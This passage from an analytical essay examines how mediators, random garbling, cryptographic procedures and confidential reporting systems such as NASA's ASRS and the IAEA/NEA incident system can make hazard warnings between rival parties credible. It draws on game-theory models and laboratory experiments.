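2. B cannot check what the mediator says, and nothing binds the mediator to tell the truth.
3. If B thinks A will fight, B concedes more, and a larger concession makes war less likely.
4. War is costly to the mediator, and a mediator with no stake in the prize cares about nothing else.

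Such a mediator will say that A is ready to fight whether or not it thinks so. B knows this and ignores the advice.

In Kydd's illustrative numbers, B holds 60% of the prize, would win a war 40% of the time and would lose the equivalent of 30% of the prize by fighting. There is an even chance that A would rather fight than accept the current division, and the mediator's information about this is right 60% of the time. If B believes the mediator, it offers A 50% of the prize on hearing "A will back down" and 58% on hearing "A will fight". Kydd's formulas then give these risks of war, as the mediator sees them:

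| What the mediator's information suggests | It says "A will back down" | It says "A will fight" |
|---|---|---|
| A will back down | 20% | 3% |
| A will fight | 30% | 5% |

The second message is safer in both rows, so a mediator who only wants peace always sends it.

A mediator that favours B wants B to keep more of the prize, so it would not urge a concession it thought unnecessary. If war harms this mediator as much as it harms B, the mediator will be honest in both rows as long as it values B's share between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as B does. A mediator that values B's share more than that would tell B to stand firm even when A was likely to fight.

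Kydd compares two warnings delivered through mediators. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe it, and Haig later admitted that he sympathized with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, about a NATO ground invasion, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes this to Russia being on Serbia's side. He also cites a rival account, in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion was unimportant.

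A mediator who is believed may still not prevent wars. Kydd concludes that mediation makes conflict less likely, but with the numbers above, an honest mediator leaves the average risk of war at 12.5%, the same as if B heard nothing. B concedes more when A is likely to fight and less when A is not, and the two effects on the risk cancel out.

The argument also applies to hazards. A scientific body that wanted only to prevent accidents would have a reason to tell B that every fault was shared. B might take advice to halt more seriously from an ally who wanted B's programme to succeed.

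### Replies to Kydd

Salamanca disputes the first two premises. A third party is unlikely to know more about A's resolve than B does unless it has talked to A. Haig's belief that Britain would fight presumably came from Margaret Thatcher's government. If the mediator commits to a known rule for passing on what it hears, its wish for peace no longer affects what it says.

Dropping only the first premise makes matters worse. Fey and Ramsay consider what would happen if Kydd's mediator had to ask A about its resolve. If B believes the mediator, A will claim to be ready to fight. If B does not, A can safely tell the mediator the truth, but doing so achieves nothing.

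Researchers also disagree about what "neutral" means. In a similar model by Rauchhaus, neutral mediators can be credible, but they prefer a settlement somewhere between the two on offer, while Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care what the settlement is. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add a penalty for lying. They argue that democracies suffer more for deceiving the parties because their press is more likely to find out.

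Kydd himself reached a different conclusion about mediators who build trust. In Kydd (2005), *The Honest Broker*, two parties would each gain from cooperating, but each fears that the other will take advantage of it. Suppose two states are considering a joint pause in a dangerous programme, with these payoffs:

- If both pause, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0.
- A state that pauses alone gets −1.
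- A state that carries on while its rival pauses gets 0.5 if it is trustworthy and 1.5 if it is not.

A trustworthy state will pause if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that its rival will too. Suppose the mediator has seen signs that B is untrustworthy. If it warns A, neither state will pause. If it reassures A, A will probably pause alone, but both states may pause, because the mediator's information may be wrong. A mediator that cares only about a joint pause will therefore reassure A, and so will one that would like B to get ahead. A can rely on the mediator's reassurance only if the mediator would rather have no pause than see either state exploited.

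Kydd finds that mediators are best at this task when they are unbiased, meaning that they dislike exploitation by either side. A moderately biased mediator can also stay honest if it deals with the same parties repeatedly and wants to protect its reputation. A warning between rivals may require both kinds of credibility, since B will want to know whether the fault is real and whether A will also stop work.

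### What the record of real mediations shows

Information does seem to matter. Savun (2008), whose results Fey and Ramsay report, estimated that mediators with no independent information about the parties had about a 1% chance of success, compared with 6% for those with a little, 18% for those with a medium amount and 40% for those with a lot. But Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the parties. A country with such close ties also has sympathies and ways to apply pressure, so the figures don't separate the effect of information from the effects of sympathy and pressure.

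The evidence Kydd cites has the same weakness. Gelpi studied mediation by state leaders in crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that a challenger did worse when it was allied with the mediator. This fits Kydd's prediction that biased mediators win concessions from their own side, but Kydd admits that many of these mediators were great powers that could have used rewards and threats. Regan found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones.

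Svensson (2007) found that in civil wars, mediators biased towards the government were effective, while those biased towards the rebels had no significant effect. Salamanca shows that this pattern could arise in his model when the rebels hold the secret and the government decides how to respond. However, a mediator can support a government without committing itself to any rule. None of these measures captures commitment, so we cannot tell from the record whether governments would believe a mediator who promised to withhold some of their warnings at random.

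### Mediators with interests of their own

A mediator would not need commitment if its own interests led it to follow the rule. Ivanov (2010) proved that, however far apart the two parties' preferences are, some mediator with its own stake can do as well for B as the best neutral mediator.

In the severity model with a bias of 1/5, for example, the best rule when A reports a serious hazard is to recommend caution of 0.6 fifteen times in sixteen and caution of 0.2 otherwise. The average severity behind such reports is 0.6. A mediator who wants B's caution to be 0.2 below the severity, such as an investor who thinks B is too careful, would therefore like caution of 0.4, halfway between the two recommendations. This makes the mediator indifferent between them and willing to randomize as the rule requires. When A reports a minor hazard, the mediator prefers to recommend 0.2, also as the rule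 requires.

But the mediator's preferences have to be just right. If it wanted caution only 0.15 below the severity, it would stay indifferent only in a different equilibrium, where it withheld two in seven serious reports. B's average loss would then be 0.0608, the same as under direct talk. A mediator that wanted caution 0.25 below the severity would not help B either.

Ivanov's helpful mediator leans the opposite way from A. A mediator who leans the same way, but less strongly, can't improve on direct talk, and neither can one who wants exactly what B wants. *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) examines a mediator who might be *more* alarmist than A. Suppose severity has four equally likely grades, from 0 to 3, and A wants caution 0.6 above the true grade. Over a hotline, B can learn at most whether the grade is 0, and its average loss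 is 0.5.

Suppose a mediator now carries A's reports to B. There is a 90% chance that the mediator is impartial and wants what B wants, and a 10% chance that it is an alarmist and wants caution one full grade higher. Only the mediator knows which it is. A reports grades 0 and 1 truthfully and sends a single message, "2 or 3", for the higher grades. An impartial mediator passes these reports on, while an alarmist changes 0 to 1 and 1 to "2 or 3". B allows for possible exaggeration by choosing caution of 0 when told 0, 0.9 when told 1, and 2.43 when told "2 or 3".

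If the true grade is 0, A would like to say 1. But the mediator has a 10% chance of exaggerating that report further, and B would then choose caution of 2.43, far more than A wants. So A tells the truth, and B's average loss falls to 0.20. B benefits from being uncertain about the mediator's motives, which has the same effect as noise on the line. The scheme fails when A's bias is above 1, and a hotline conveys nothing in that case either.

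*Hierarchical cheap talk*, by Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, examines chains of intermediaries who all have stakes in the outcome. If no one randomizes, such a chain cannot convey more information than direct talk can. This matches the earlier result that a mediator has to use chance to improve on direct talk. In Mechtenberg and Münster's example, the chance comes from uncertainty about who the mediator is.

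### The temptation to pass on every warning

In a footnote, Kydd objects to the theory of mediation as a whole. The theory requires the mediator to keep the parties honest by sometimes allowing a conflict that it has enough information to prevent. Kydd doubts that a mediator who wanted peace would do this.

The three-response game has the same problem. Suppose the mediator uses the rule equivalent to the pigeons, advising a halt for half of all "shared" reports, chosen by coin flip, and precautions in every other case. A reports a shared fault, and the coin flip means the mediator should withhold the warning. The mediator has good reason to believe A, since the rule gives A no incentive to lie. If the mediator follows the rule, A gets 0 and B gets 2. If it passes the warning on anyway, A gets 2 and B gets 3, so both governments are better off when it breaks the rule.

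But if the mediator always does this and B comes to expect it, the two states again have, in effect, a perfect line between them. B takes any other advice to mean that the fault is local and carries on, so A starts to report a shared fault whatever the facts. The mediator then advises a halt after every report, and B learns nothing and averages 2, as under direct talk. B would do slightly better, averaging 2.05, with a careless mediator who lost nine warnings in ten.

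The scheme can fail even if the mediator follows the rule. Under the one-in-two rule, B is only just willing to take precautions when it gets no warning, so the slightest suspicion that the mediator passes on every warning will make B carry on without them. If the rule is to pass on only 40% of warnings, B will keep taking precautions as long as it thinks there is no more than a 1/6 chance that the mediator secretly passes on all of them. Neither state loses more than 0.10 on average from this change.

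One remedy is to keep the mediator's staff from seeing a report until a machine has tossed the coin, much as some surveys on sensitive subjects scramble an answer before the interviewer sees it. Another is to change what A gains by reporting. *Indirect Persuasion*, by Deb, Pai and Said, considers an organisation that cannot commit to garbling an informed agent's messages, and whose audience sees those messages directly. The organisation can still do as well as it would with the best garbling if it can commit to an employment contract with the agent. A contract with a sovereign state would be much harder to enforce, so this remedy may just replace one commitment problem with another.

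### Checking the mediator's record

B cannot tell from its own experience whether the mediator keeps to the rule, because it never sees the warnings the mediator withholds. An auditor with access to both A's reports and the mediator's advice could check by comparing them, without needing to know whether the faults were real.

Under the one-in-two rule, the chance that an honest mediator forwards five "shared" reports in a row is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so five out of five would be good evidence of cheating. If the rule withholds only one warning in ten, an honest mediator forwards five in a row 59% of the time, and the chance of an unbroken run falls below 5% only after 29 reports. At one such report a year, an auditor would need five years to test the first rule and 29 to test the second. Rules that withhold warnings often are therefore easier to audit, which counts in their favour regardless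 of the payoffs.

A mediator who cheats only sometimes is harder to catch. One who passes on three-quarters of warnings when the rule is one in two will pass on five in a row only 24% of the time. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation needs about 23 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting the cheating.

Checking the coin tosses would be much faster. The auditor could toss all the coins in advance, keep a sealed list and release one result to the mediator for each new report. If the mediator then passed on even one warning contrary to the coin toss, that would prove a breach, even in the first year.

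However, the audit itself can leak information. If the auditor announces that it has checked one report of a shared fault, and B has received no warning, B knows what the mediator withheld. The auditor should therefore see the reports only after B has had to act, and say only whether the mediator kept to the rule. An auditor with earlier access would face the same temptation as the mediator. The audit will deter cheating only if the mediator loses something when caught, such as its funding or its role.

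### Replacing the mediator with a procedure

Two states cannot simply toss the mediator's coin themselves. In the jointly controlled lottery, both states see the result, which is fine for deciding whether talks continue. Withholding warnings at random requires a coin that A can't rig, and B must not be able to tell a withheld warning from a report of "local". If A holds the coin, it will always claim that the result was to send the warning. If B holds it, B has to see A's report to apply the result.

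Two helpers, C and D, could solve this without either of them learning what A reported:

1. A gives each helper a 0 or a 1. If the fault is local, A picks one of the two numbers at random and gives it to both. If the fault is shared, it gives them different numbers, choosing at random who gets which.
2. C and D toss a coin out of sight of A and B.
3. On heads, each helper forwards its own number to B. On tails, they pick a new number at random and both send that.
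4. B halts if the two numbers differ and takes precautions if they match.

B gets different numbers for half of all shared faults and for no local ones, as with the pigeons. Each helper sees only a random digit, so neither is tempted to make sure a serious warning gets through. But C and D could learn everything by comparing their numbers, and either could cause a false alarm by changing its own. A working procedure needs ways to detect this.

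Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more players can use private conversations to replace a mediator who coordinates their moves. Françoise Forges extended the result to players with secrets. Elchanan Ben-Porath later found a method for three players, provided they can punish anyone who departs from the procedure. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) concludes from this work that a mediator adds nothing to warnings from at least three senders, or from two if the players have a suitable punishment. Later versions of these methods also withstand collusion by groups up to a certain size. Helpers such as C and D know nothing about the fault and have no stake in it, so they have no particular reason either to cheat or to make the effort to be accurate.

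Cryptography can remove the helpers as well. Imagine that A prepares two sealed envelopes. If the fault is shared, A puts a note saying "halt" in one at random and leaves the other empty. If the fault is local, A leaves both empty. B opens one envelope without A seeing which, and burns the other unopened. B finds the note half the time when the fault is shared and never when it is local.

With paper envelopes, B could open both, or A could put a note in each. A cryptographic method called oblivious transfer lets B read exactly one of two encrypted messages without A learning which. Zero-knowledge proofs would let A prove that at most one message contained "halt" without revealing anything else.

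Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, used related tools to replace a mediator in games between two players. Their players have no secrets to report. The mediator they replace privately tells each player which move to make, and their procedure gives each player its own instruction without revealing the other's. The result rests on two main assumptions:

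- Neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption, which in turn requires that certain mathematical problems really are hard.
- If one player cheats or quits partway through, the other can respond with a move that makes this unprofitable.

The first assumption explains why the procedure can succeed where ordinary talk between two parties fails. Game theorists normally assume that players can carry out any calculation, and such a player could read both encrypted messages. Rival states employ some of the world's best codebreakers, but the encryption has to hold only until B must act. Quitting is a smaller problem for warnings than for the original games, because A never sees the result and so can't quit when it is bad.

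To produce a warning, the procedure must also use A's secret report, and Dodis, Halevi and Rabin's games do not include such a report. More general methods, known as secure computation, can handle secret reports. Researchers have proposed them for satellite operators who want to predict collisions without revealing their orbits.

These methods guarantee that the two states apply the rule correctly, but they don't detect whether A has entered the same fault before. If A and B ran the exchange every month, A could repeat its warning until it got through, which would defeat the scheme just as sending extra pigeons would. A mediator who keeps records can refuse a second entry, but in the encrypted procedure nobody would notice it.

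## What experiments have found

A noisy channel or a mediator helps only if the people using it understand what the noise does. A has to see that the noise makes it safe to be honest, and B that a reassuring message may arrive even when A sent a warning. Economists have tested whether people understand this, mostly by having students play abstract games for small sums.

### The pigeon game with real players

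In *Mediated Talk: An Experiment*, a draft from 2019, Blume and colleagues took a game very like the carrier-pigeon example into a laboratory at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The 456 students saw only two "situations" and three lettered actions, but the payoffs have the same structure as those of the three-response game. Put in terms of faults, with A's payoff first, they were:

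| | B halts | B takes precautions | B carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault is shared | 110, 120 | 60, 100 | 10, 0 |
| Fault is local to A | 80, 0 | 130, 90 | 10, 120 |

The two faults were equally likely. In direct talk, A chose one of two messages and B saw it. In mediated talk, a computer relayed A's message using a rule that both players knew. It always passed on "local" unchanged, but when A reported "shared", it sent B either "shared" or "local" with equal probability.

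In theory, direct talk conveys no information here, so B always takes precautions and each side averages 95. The mediator makes an honest equilibrium possible, in which A averages 107.5 and B averages 100. In Myerson's version, losing half the warnings left B exactly indifferent about taking precautions after hearing "local", so Blume and colleagues chose payoffs that give B a clear reason to take them.

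Each student kept the same role for 60 rounds, with a new random partner each time, and learned after every round what the facts had been. Behaviour changed a good deal between the first ten rounds and the last ten:

| | Direct talk, first ten | Direct talk, last ten | Mediator, first ten | Mediator, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reports a local fault honestly | 39% | 12% | 79% | 75% |
| B halts after hearing "shared" | 48% | 13% | 83% | 68% |
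| B halts when the fault really is shared | 42% | 13% | 37% | 35% |
| A's average payoff | 80.5 | 80.9 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| B's average payoff | 84.7 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

When players talked directly, senders were at first more honest than theory predicts, which economists call over-communication. But senders who admitted to a local fault often saw the receiver carry on, which left those senders with 10 points. By the end, nearly all senders reported a shared fault whatever the facts, and receivers learned to discount the message. With the mediator, most senders were honest from the start and stayed that way.

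But the mediator helped less than it could have. In the last ten rounds, senders still raised a false alarm for a quarter of local faults, which Blume and colleagues call under-communication. With these payoffs, B should halt on hearing "shared" only if A raises a false alarm for fewer than about 22% of local faults. At 25%, halting earns B about 96 on average, while taking precautions earns about 98. The receivers who took precautions after a warning, which happened 30% of the time, were therefore responding sensibly to the senders they faced.

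Receivers also carried on 23% of the time after hearing "local", which was a mistake whatever A's strategy. The computer turns so many warnings into "local" that the chance of a shared fault after that message is always at least 1/3, and carrying on is the better choice only when the chance is below about 23%. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the players were treating the mediator as if it were a hotline. Such players may be common. In a later overview, Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego in which more commitment to a garbling rule did let more information through, but some senders behaved as if they could not commit at all.

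Because of these mistakes, receivers in both treatments earned less than the 95 they could have averaged by ignoring every message and always taking precautions. The mediator reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. This weakens the main argument for proposing the scheme to a government, which is that the receiver gains. Students who misread a rule after a short briefing may not predict how a foreign ministry would act with months to study it. But the students also had 60 rounds of practice and exact payoffs on the screen, and no ministry will have either.

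The draft reported that wording made no difference. Whether senders described the facts ("the situation is *s*") or asked for an action ("choose *L*"), they behaved in much the same way by the end. In the version published in 2023, however, Blume and colleagues found that mediation improves communication only when the language fits the mediator's rule.

Standard theory can't explain this result. If a mediator garbled the word "local" and always passed on "shared", the two players could in principle swap the meanings of the words and get the same benefit as before. Blume and colleagues instead assumed, much as Farrell and Rabin do, that people start from the ordinary meanings and reason a step or two from there. Their prediction fitted the data, while several more conventional ways of choosing among equilibria all predicted the same wrong outcome. A mediator between states would have a similar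 problem if it issued a bland notice that officials were supposed to read as "there may have been a warning".

### More honesty, but no more peace

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the case where both sides hold secrets. They used Hörner and colleagues' model of two rivals who may each be strong or weak. Their 144 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, played for a prize of 100 points. A fight reduced the prize to 70 points, which two players of equal strength split evenly. A strong player facing a weak one got all 70.

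In direct talk, the two players simultaneously claimed to be strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points, or walked out, and they fought if their demands totaled more than 100. With mediation, each sent a private message to a computer, which proposed a division or quit. Either player could reject the proposal and fight.

In half the sessions, each player had an even chance of being strong. The computer then used the rule that should produce the most peace:

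| Reports | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposed 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposed 70 for the strong player with probability 5/8, and 50 each otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposed 50 each half the time, and otherwise quit |

If everyone is honest and accepts every proposal, peace holds 87.5% of the time. In the other sessions, only a third of players were strong. Under the best rule for those sessions, the mediator conceals nothing and quits more often, which should keep the peace 78% of the time. A screen at the front of the room showed the rule throughout. In a third treatment, another student played the mediator and could make any proposal.

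| | Direct talk | Student mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admit it, half strong | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players who admit it, a third strong | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Peace, half strong | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Peace, a third strong | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Weak players were about twice as willing to admit weakness to the computer mediator as to their rival, but peace was no more frequent with the mediator. The small differences between mediation and direct talk could easily be due to chance. If anything, the setup favoured the mediator, because players who talked directly lacked the kind of public lottery that the best direct agreement needs.

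Part of the shortfall came from weak players who still bluffed, so the computer received two reports of "strong" and quit more often than it should have. When half the players were strong, the strong players who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

They had a good reason. If everyone is honest, a strong player offered 50 should put the chance that its rival is strong at 4/7. Fighting would then bring it 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, the same as accepting. But if one weak player in ten bluffs, some of the rivals who reported "strong" are weak, so fighting is worth about 50.3 and the strong player should reject the offer. It gains only a fraction of a point, but if all strong players reason this way, the chance of peace drops from 87.5% to about 53%.

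Casella and colleagues prove that this sudden drop does not depend on the particular numbers they chose. It occurs whenever the best rule works by hiding from a strong player whether its rival is weak, no matter how rare the lies are. In this model, the mediator's whole advantage over direct talk comes from that concealment, so the advantage depends on the most fragile part of the rule. Even with perfect honesty, there is a second equilibrium in which strong players reject every equal split because each expects the others to.

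The students were more peaceable than the calculation suggests. Strong players accepted equal splits a little under 60% of the time, when by then they should have rejected them all. In the sessions with even odds, 93% of the subjects, when strong, gave up less than 5% of what the best strategy would have earned them. Casella and colleagues think a large part of the explanation is that players had little to lose from choices that caused a lot of fighting. Only 5 of the 72 subjects in those sessions reported honestly every time and accepted every equal split when strong.

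The rule for the other sessions concealed nothing, so it had no cliff edge, but strong players in those sessions often claimed to be weak and then rejected what they were offered. A strong player gets 70 from a weak rival whether the two agree or fight, so it lost nothing by doing this. Casella and colleagues suggest that some players may have preferred to start the fight themselves instead of leaving it to the computer.

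One possible fix is a rule that achieves less peace in theory but still works if a few players lie. If each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, the mediator could always propose 70 for a strong player and 30 for a weak one, but propose an equal split to two strong players only one time in five. This should keep the peace 80% of the time, and strong players would still have reason to accept their offers if a few weak players bluffed. Casella and colleagues give these numbers but did not test the rule. Because it hides no information, two states could do as well with a fair public lottery and no mediator. Casella and colleagues also suggest looking for rules that people can follow without much strategic thought.

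Casella and colleagues paid the student mediators 60 points if both players accepted a proposal, 40 for quitting and 20 if either player refused. When half of all players were strong and both players in a pair claimed to be, the students quit 36% of the time, compared with 50% for the computer. They were also reluctant to quit when only a third of players were strong. Weak players were less honest with the students than with the computer. These results fit the worry that a mediator who wants peace will not carry out its threat to quit, though Casella and colleagues regard this treatment as exploratory. The students had no announced rule to keep to and no reputation to protect, so a professional mediator might be more willing to quit.

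The one-in-ten figure is the most worrying one for rival states. A government offered equal limits on its programme would have to believe that its rival almost never bluffs, and few governments believe that.

### Noise in answers to sensitive questions

Survey researchers have used deliberate noise for much longer than game theorists have studied it. In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a method, now called randomised response, for asking people about matters such as drug use or tax evasion. In the version that Blume and colleagues describe, the respondent rolls a die in private. On a roll of 1 to 4, the question is "Do you have the trait?", and on a 5 or 6 it is the opposite. The researcher hears only "yes" or "no".

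If 20% of respondents use drugs and everyone answers truthfully, two-thirds of the users and one-third of everyone else say yes, so 40% of the sample says yes. The researcher can calculate the true figure of 20% from that total. Only one "yes" in three comes from a user, so no single answer reveals whether that person uses drugs.

The calculation breaks down quickly if people don't follow the instructions. If half of the users said "no" whatever the die showed, 33% of the sample would say yes, and the researcher would conclude that nobody used drugs.

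Blume, Lai and Lim tested the method as a game in *Eliciting private information with noise* (2019). Respondents lost money if their answers made others more likely to think they had the trait, and earned a bonus for telling the truth. The bonus was too small to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning, but large enough when randomisation gave respondents some cover. The noise made people more truthful, even when the truth counted against them. An earlier version of the paper (2013) also found significantly more truthful answers with randomisation. However, the game has many equilibria, and the subjects' behaviour fitted the partly truthful ones best. A researcher who assumed that everyone was honest would therefore have miscounted the people with the trait.

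This is weak evidence about warnings because Blume and colleagues paid their subjects a bonus to value honesty, and nobody pays states to do so. The respondent holds the die and can ignore it, just as A can ignore a coin it has promised to toss, so the method works only for people who put some value on honesty for its own sake.

Noise can also deter honest people. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments, reported in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, and found that respondents with nothing to hide worried that an innocent "yes" would look like a confession. As a result, randomised response could produce lower estimates of a sensitive trait than asking directly. This fear does not arise in the pigeon game, because a state with a local fault is glad if B suspects a shared one, but it could easily arise for a state that minds looking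 careless.

If researchers can't trust respondents to follow the die, they can add the noise themselves after respondents answer. Chassang and Zehnder call this hard garbling in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, which studies employees who fear retaliation for reporting a manager. The survey might record a complaint for a random share of the employees who said they had none. A manager who sees a complaint then can't be sure that the employee made it, and the employee can't undo the noise. Hard garbling is much closer to mediation than Warner's die is, because a third party adds the noise.

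*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* reports that hard garbling worked better than direct questions in the laboratory, as theory predicts. Randomised response also worked better than expected. In theory, it should do no better than a direct question, because a frightened employee will always give the safe answer.

Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath tested garbling in a survey of workers in Bangladeshi garment factories and found that more workers reported harassment. Unlike students in a laboratory, these workers had real managers to fear. But an employer can learn how common harassment is from hundreds of garbled answers without knowing whether any one of them is true. Between rival states, B usually has a single warning about a single fault, so it can't average out the noise.

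### How much honesty to expect without a mediator

A mediator has less to add if people are already more honest than theory predicts. Experiments often find such honesty, which is known as over-communication. After some 25 years of these experiments, Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, question whether the few messages that experimenters usually allow are enough to study it. Some people will tell the truth even against their own interest, which is probably why randomised response did better than expected in Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory.

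In the Hong Kong experiment, a mediator should in theory have raised the share of shared faults that led to a halt from zero to 50%. In the first ten rounds, the share was 42% with direct talk and 37% with the mediator, a difference that could be due to chance. The mediator did better only after players had learned to lie and to expect lies, when the share with direct talk had fallen to 13%.

In early rounds of direct talk, though, honest senders did worse when receivers believed them about local faults, and receivers who believed false alarms halted unnecessarily. The mediator's advantage in A's average payoff was about 9 points in the first ten rounds and 5 in the last ten. At the start, the mediator added little to the number of real warnings that got through, but it protected both sides from these losses.

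The New York experiment fits the pattern much less well. Participants were often dishonest when they talked directly, so a mediator had room to help. Mediation made them somewhat more honest, but it did not make peace more common.

It is hard to say which rounds of the Hong Kong experiment rival governments would resemble, but the last ten seem the better guide. The mediator improved the warnings themselves most in those rounds. Governments employ people whose job is to suspect the other side and who have decades of other warnings to learn from. However, rival governments may exchange only one or two serious warnings about a new technology, so they could not learn from earlier rounds of the same game.

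## How existing bodies handle confidential hazard reports

Pilots, nuclear regulators and satellite companies already report dangers to third parties that promise confidentiality. Most of these third parties address reluctance to report. An aviation regulator would believe a pilot who admitted flying too low, but it might also suspend her licence, so a promise of confidentiality can persuade her to speak. In the three-response game, A is eager to warn B but B won't believe the warning, and confidentiality can't by itself make it convincing.

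### Pilots and their regulator

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to a crash on 1 December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Dulles Airport in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

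The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the body that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. So it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA has no power over pilots' licences, but the FAA, which the warnings are meant for, pays for its work as go-between.

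The procedure, as set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form describing a hazard or a mistake. A strip on the form identifies the sender.
2. NASA's analysts check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it to the authorities with the names still on it.
3. In all other cases, NASA stamps the strip, returns it to the sender as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the sender or other people in the report.
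4. NASA passes urgent information to the FAA and others who can act on it, without the names.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an analyst may phone the sender to clarify details before NASA returns the identification strip. NASA destroys the original report at the end of the process.

The receipt gives the sender limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation that it learns of from another source, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been accidental and must not involve a crime, a crash or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years.

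This immunity depends on sending a report and hardly at all on its content, so a pilot gains nothing by making a near miss sound worse than it was. She is also not competing with the FAA, so she has no general wish to slow it down. Her bias in the severity model is therefore close to zero, and NASA can pass on what she says without having to discourage exaggeration.

The FAA and NASA have also found practical ways to make their promises to people who file reports credible. The FAA's circular has no legal force of its own, but a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish people. Once NASA has returned the identification strip and destroyed the original report, it has no name to reveal. Reports of fatal crashes, for which confidentiality would be hardest to maintain, are not confidential.

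The FAA states that nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System under NASA's management. The FAA has an interest in saying so, but the number of reports also suggests that people trust the system. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 106,087 in 2023. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. These figures overstate trust somewhat, because some people report mainly to get the immunity and some organisations automatically forward copies of their internal reports.

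NASA had issued over 8,150 safety alerts by April 2026, or about one for every 280 reports. A 2023 alert concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge the painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Its staff could inspect the markings, so the airport didn't need to consider the pilot's motives.

It is harder to establish whether all this has prevented accidents, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many there would have been without it. Reports alone are not enough. In January 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The Associated Press' *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision* describes scores of ASRS reports from the previous two decades about the area's crowded skies. In May 2024, for example, a military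 helicopter had passed 300 feet below an airliner.

NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), can pass warnings on but has no authority to fix hazards. The FAA told ABC News that it uses many sources of data besides ASRS. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists, among the board's findings, a failure by the FAA and the army to share and analyse data that could have revealed the risk. Pilots had been willing to report the danger before the collision, but the organisations that could have removed it did too little. The theory of mediation leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes that B, the recipient, responds as soon as it believes the advice.

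### Rival states that report reactor faults

ASRS mediates between individuals and their own government. The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) is closer to the case of rival states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs it jointly with the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) lists 35 participants, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, India and Pakistan.

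Each country appoints a coordinator, who decides which events at its nuclear power plants would interest other countries. The coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month if the information is urgent. The main report comes later and gives the date, the plant's characteristics, what happened, why, and what the operator did about it. Reporting is voluntary, though the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges its members to share important experience through such channels. The IAEA publishes the procedure in *IRS Guidelines* (2022).

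The public can't read the reports, and users get passwords according to what they need to know. The Nuclear Energy Agency says this restriction encourages people in the industry to be open about incidents. According to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting for National Coordinators of the International Reporting System*, the organisers of the coordinators' 2023 meeting gave the presentations only to participants, for official use, and left each country to decide who else at home should see them.

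None of this hides one government's report from another. An Indian coordinator who describes a failed valve is also telling Pakistan's experts about it. The confidentiality protects governments and operators from newspapers, voters and perhaps lawyers, whereas a mediator in the theory would have to keep some of A's report from B. The public summaries obscure some information by making no comparisons between countries or reactor types, but members with database access can see much more.

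Members appear willing to accept this because knowing about a faulty valve rarely gives a rival much advantage. The most sensitive matters stay out of the exchange. The IAEA safety guide *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* leaves out experience related to nuclear security, mainly because some of it may have to stay confidential.

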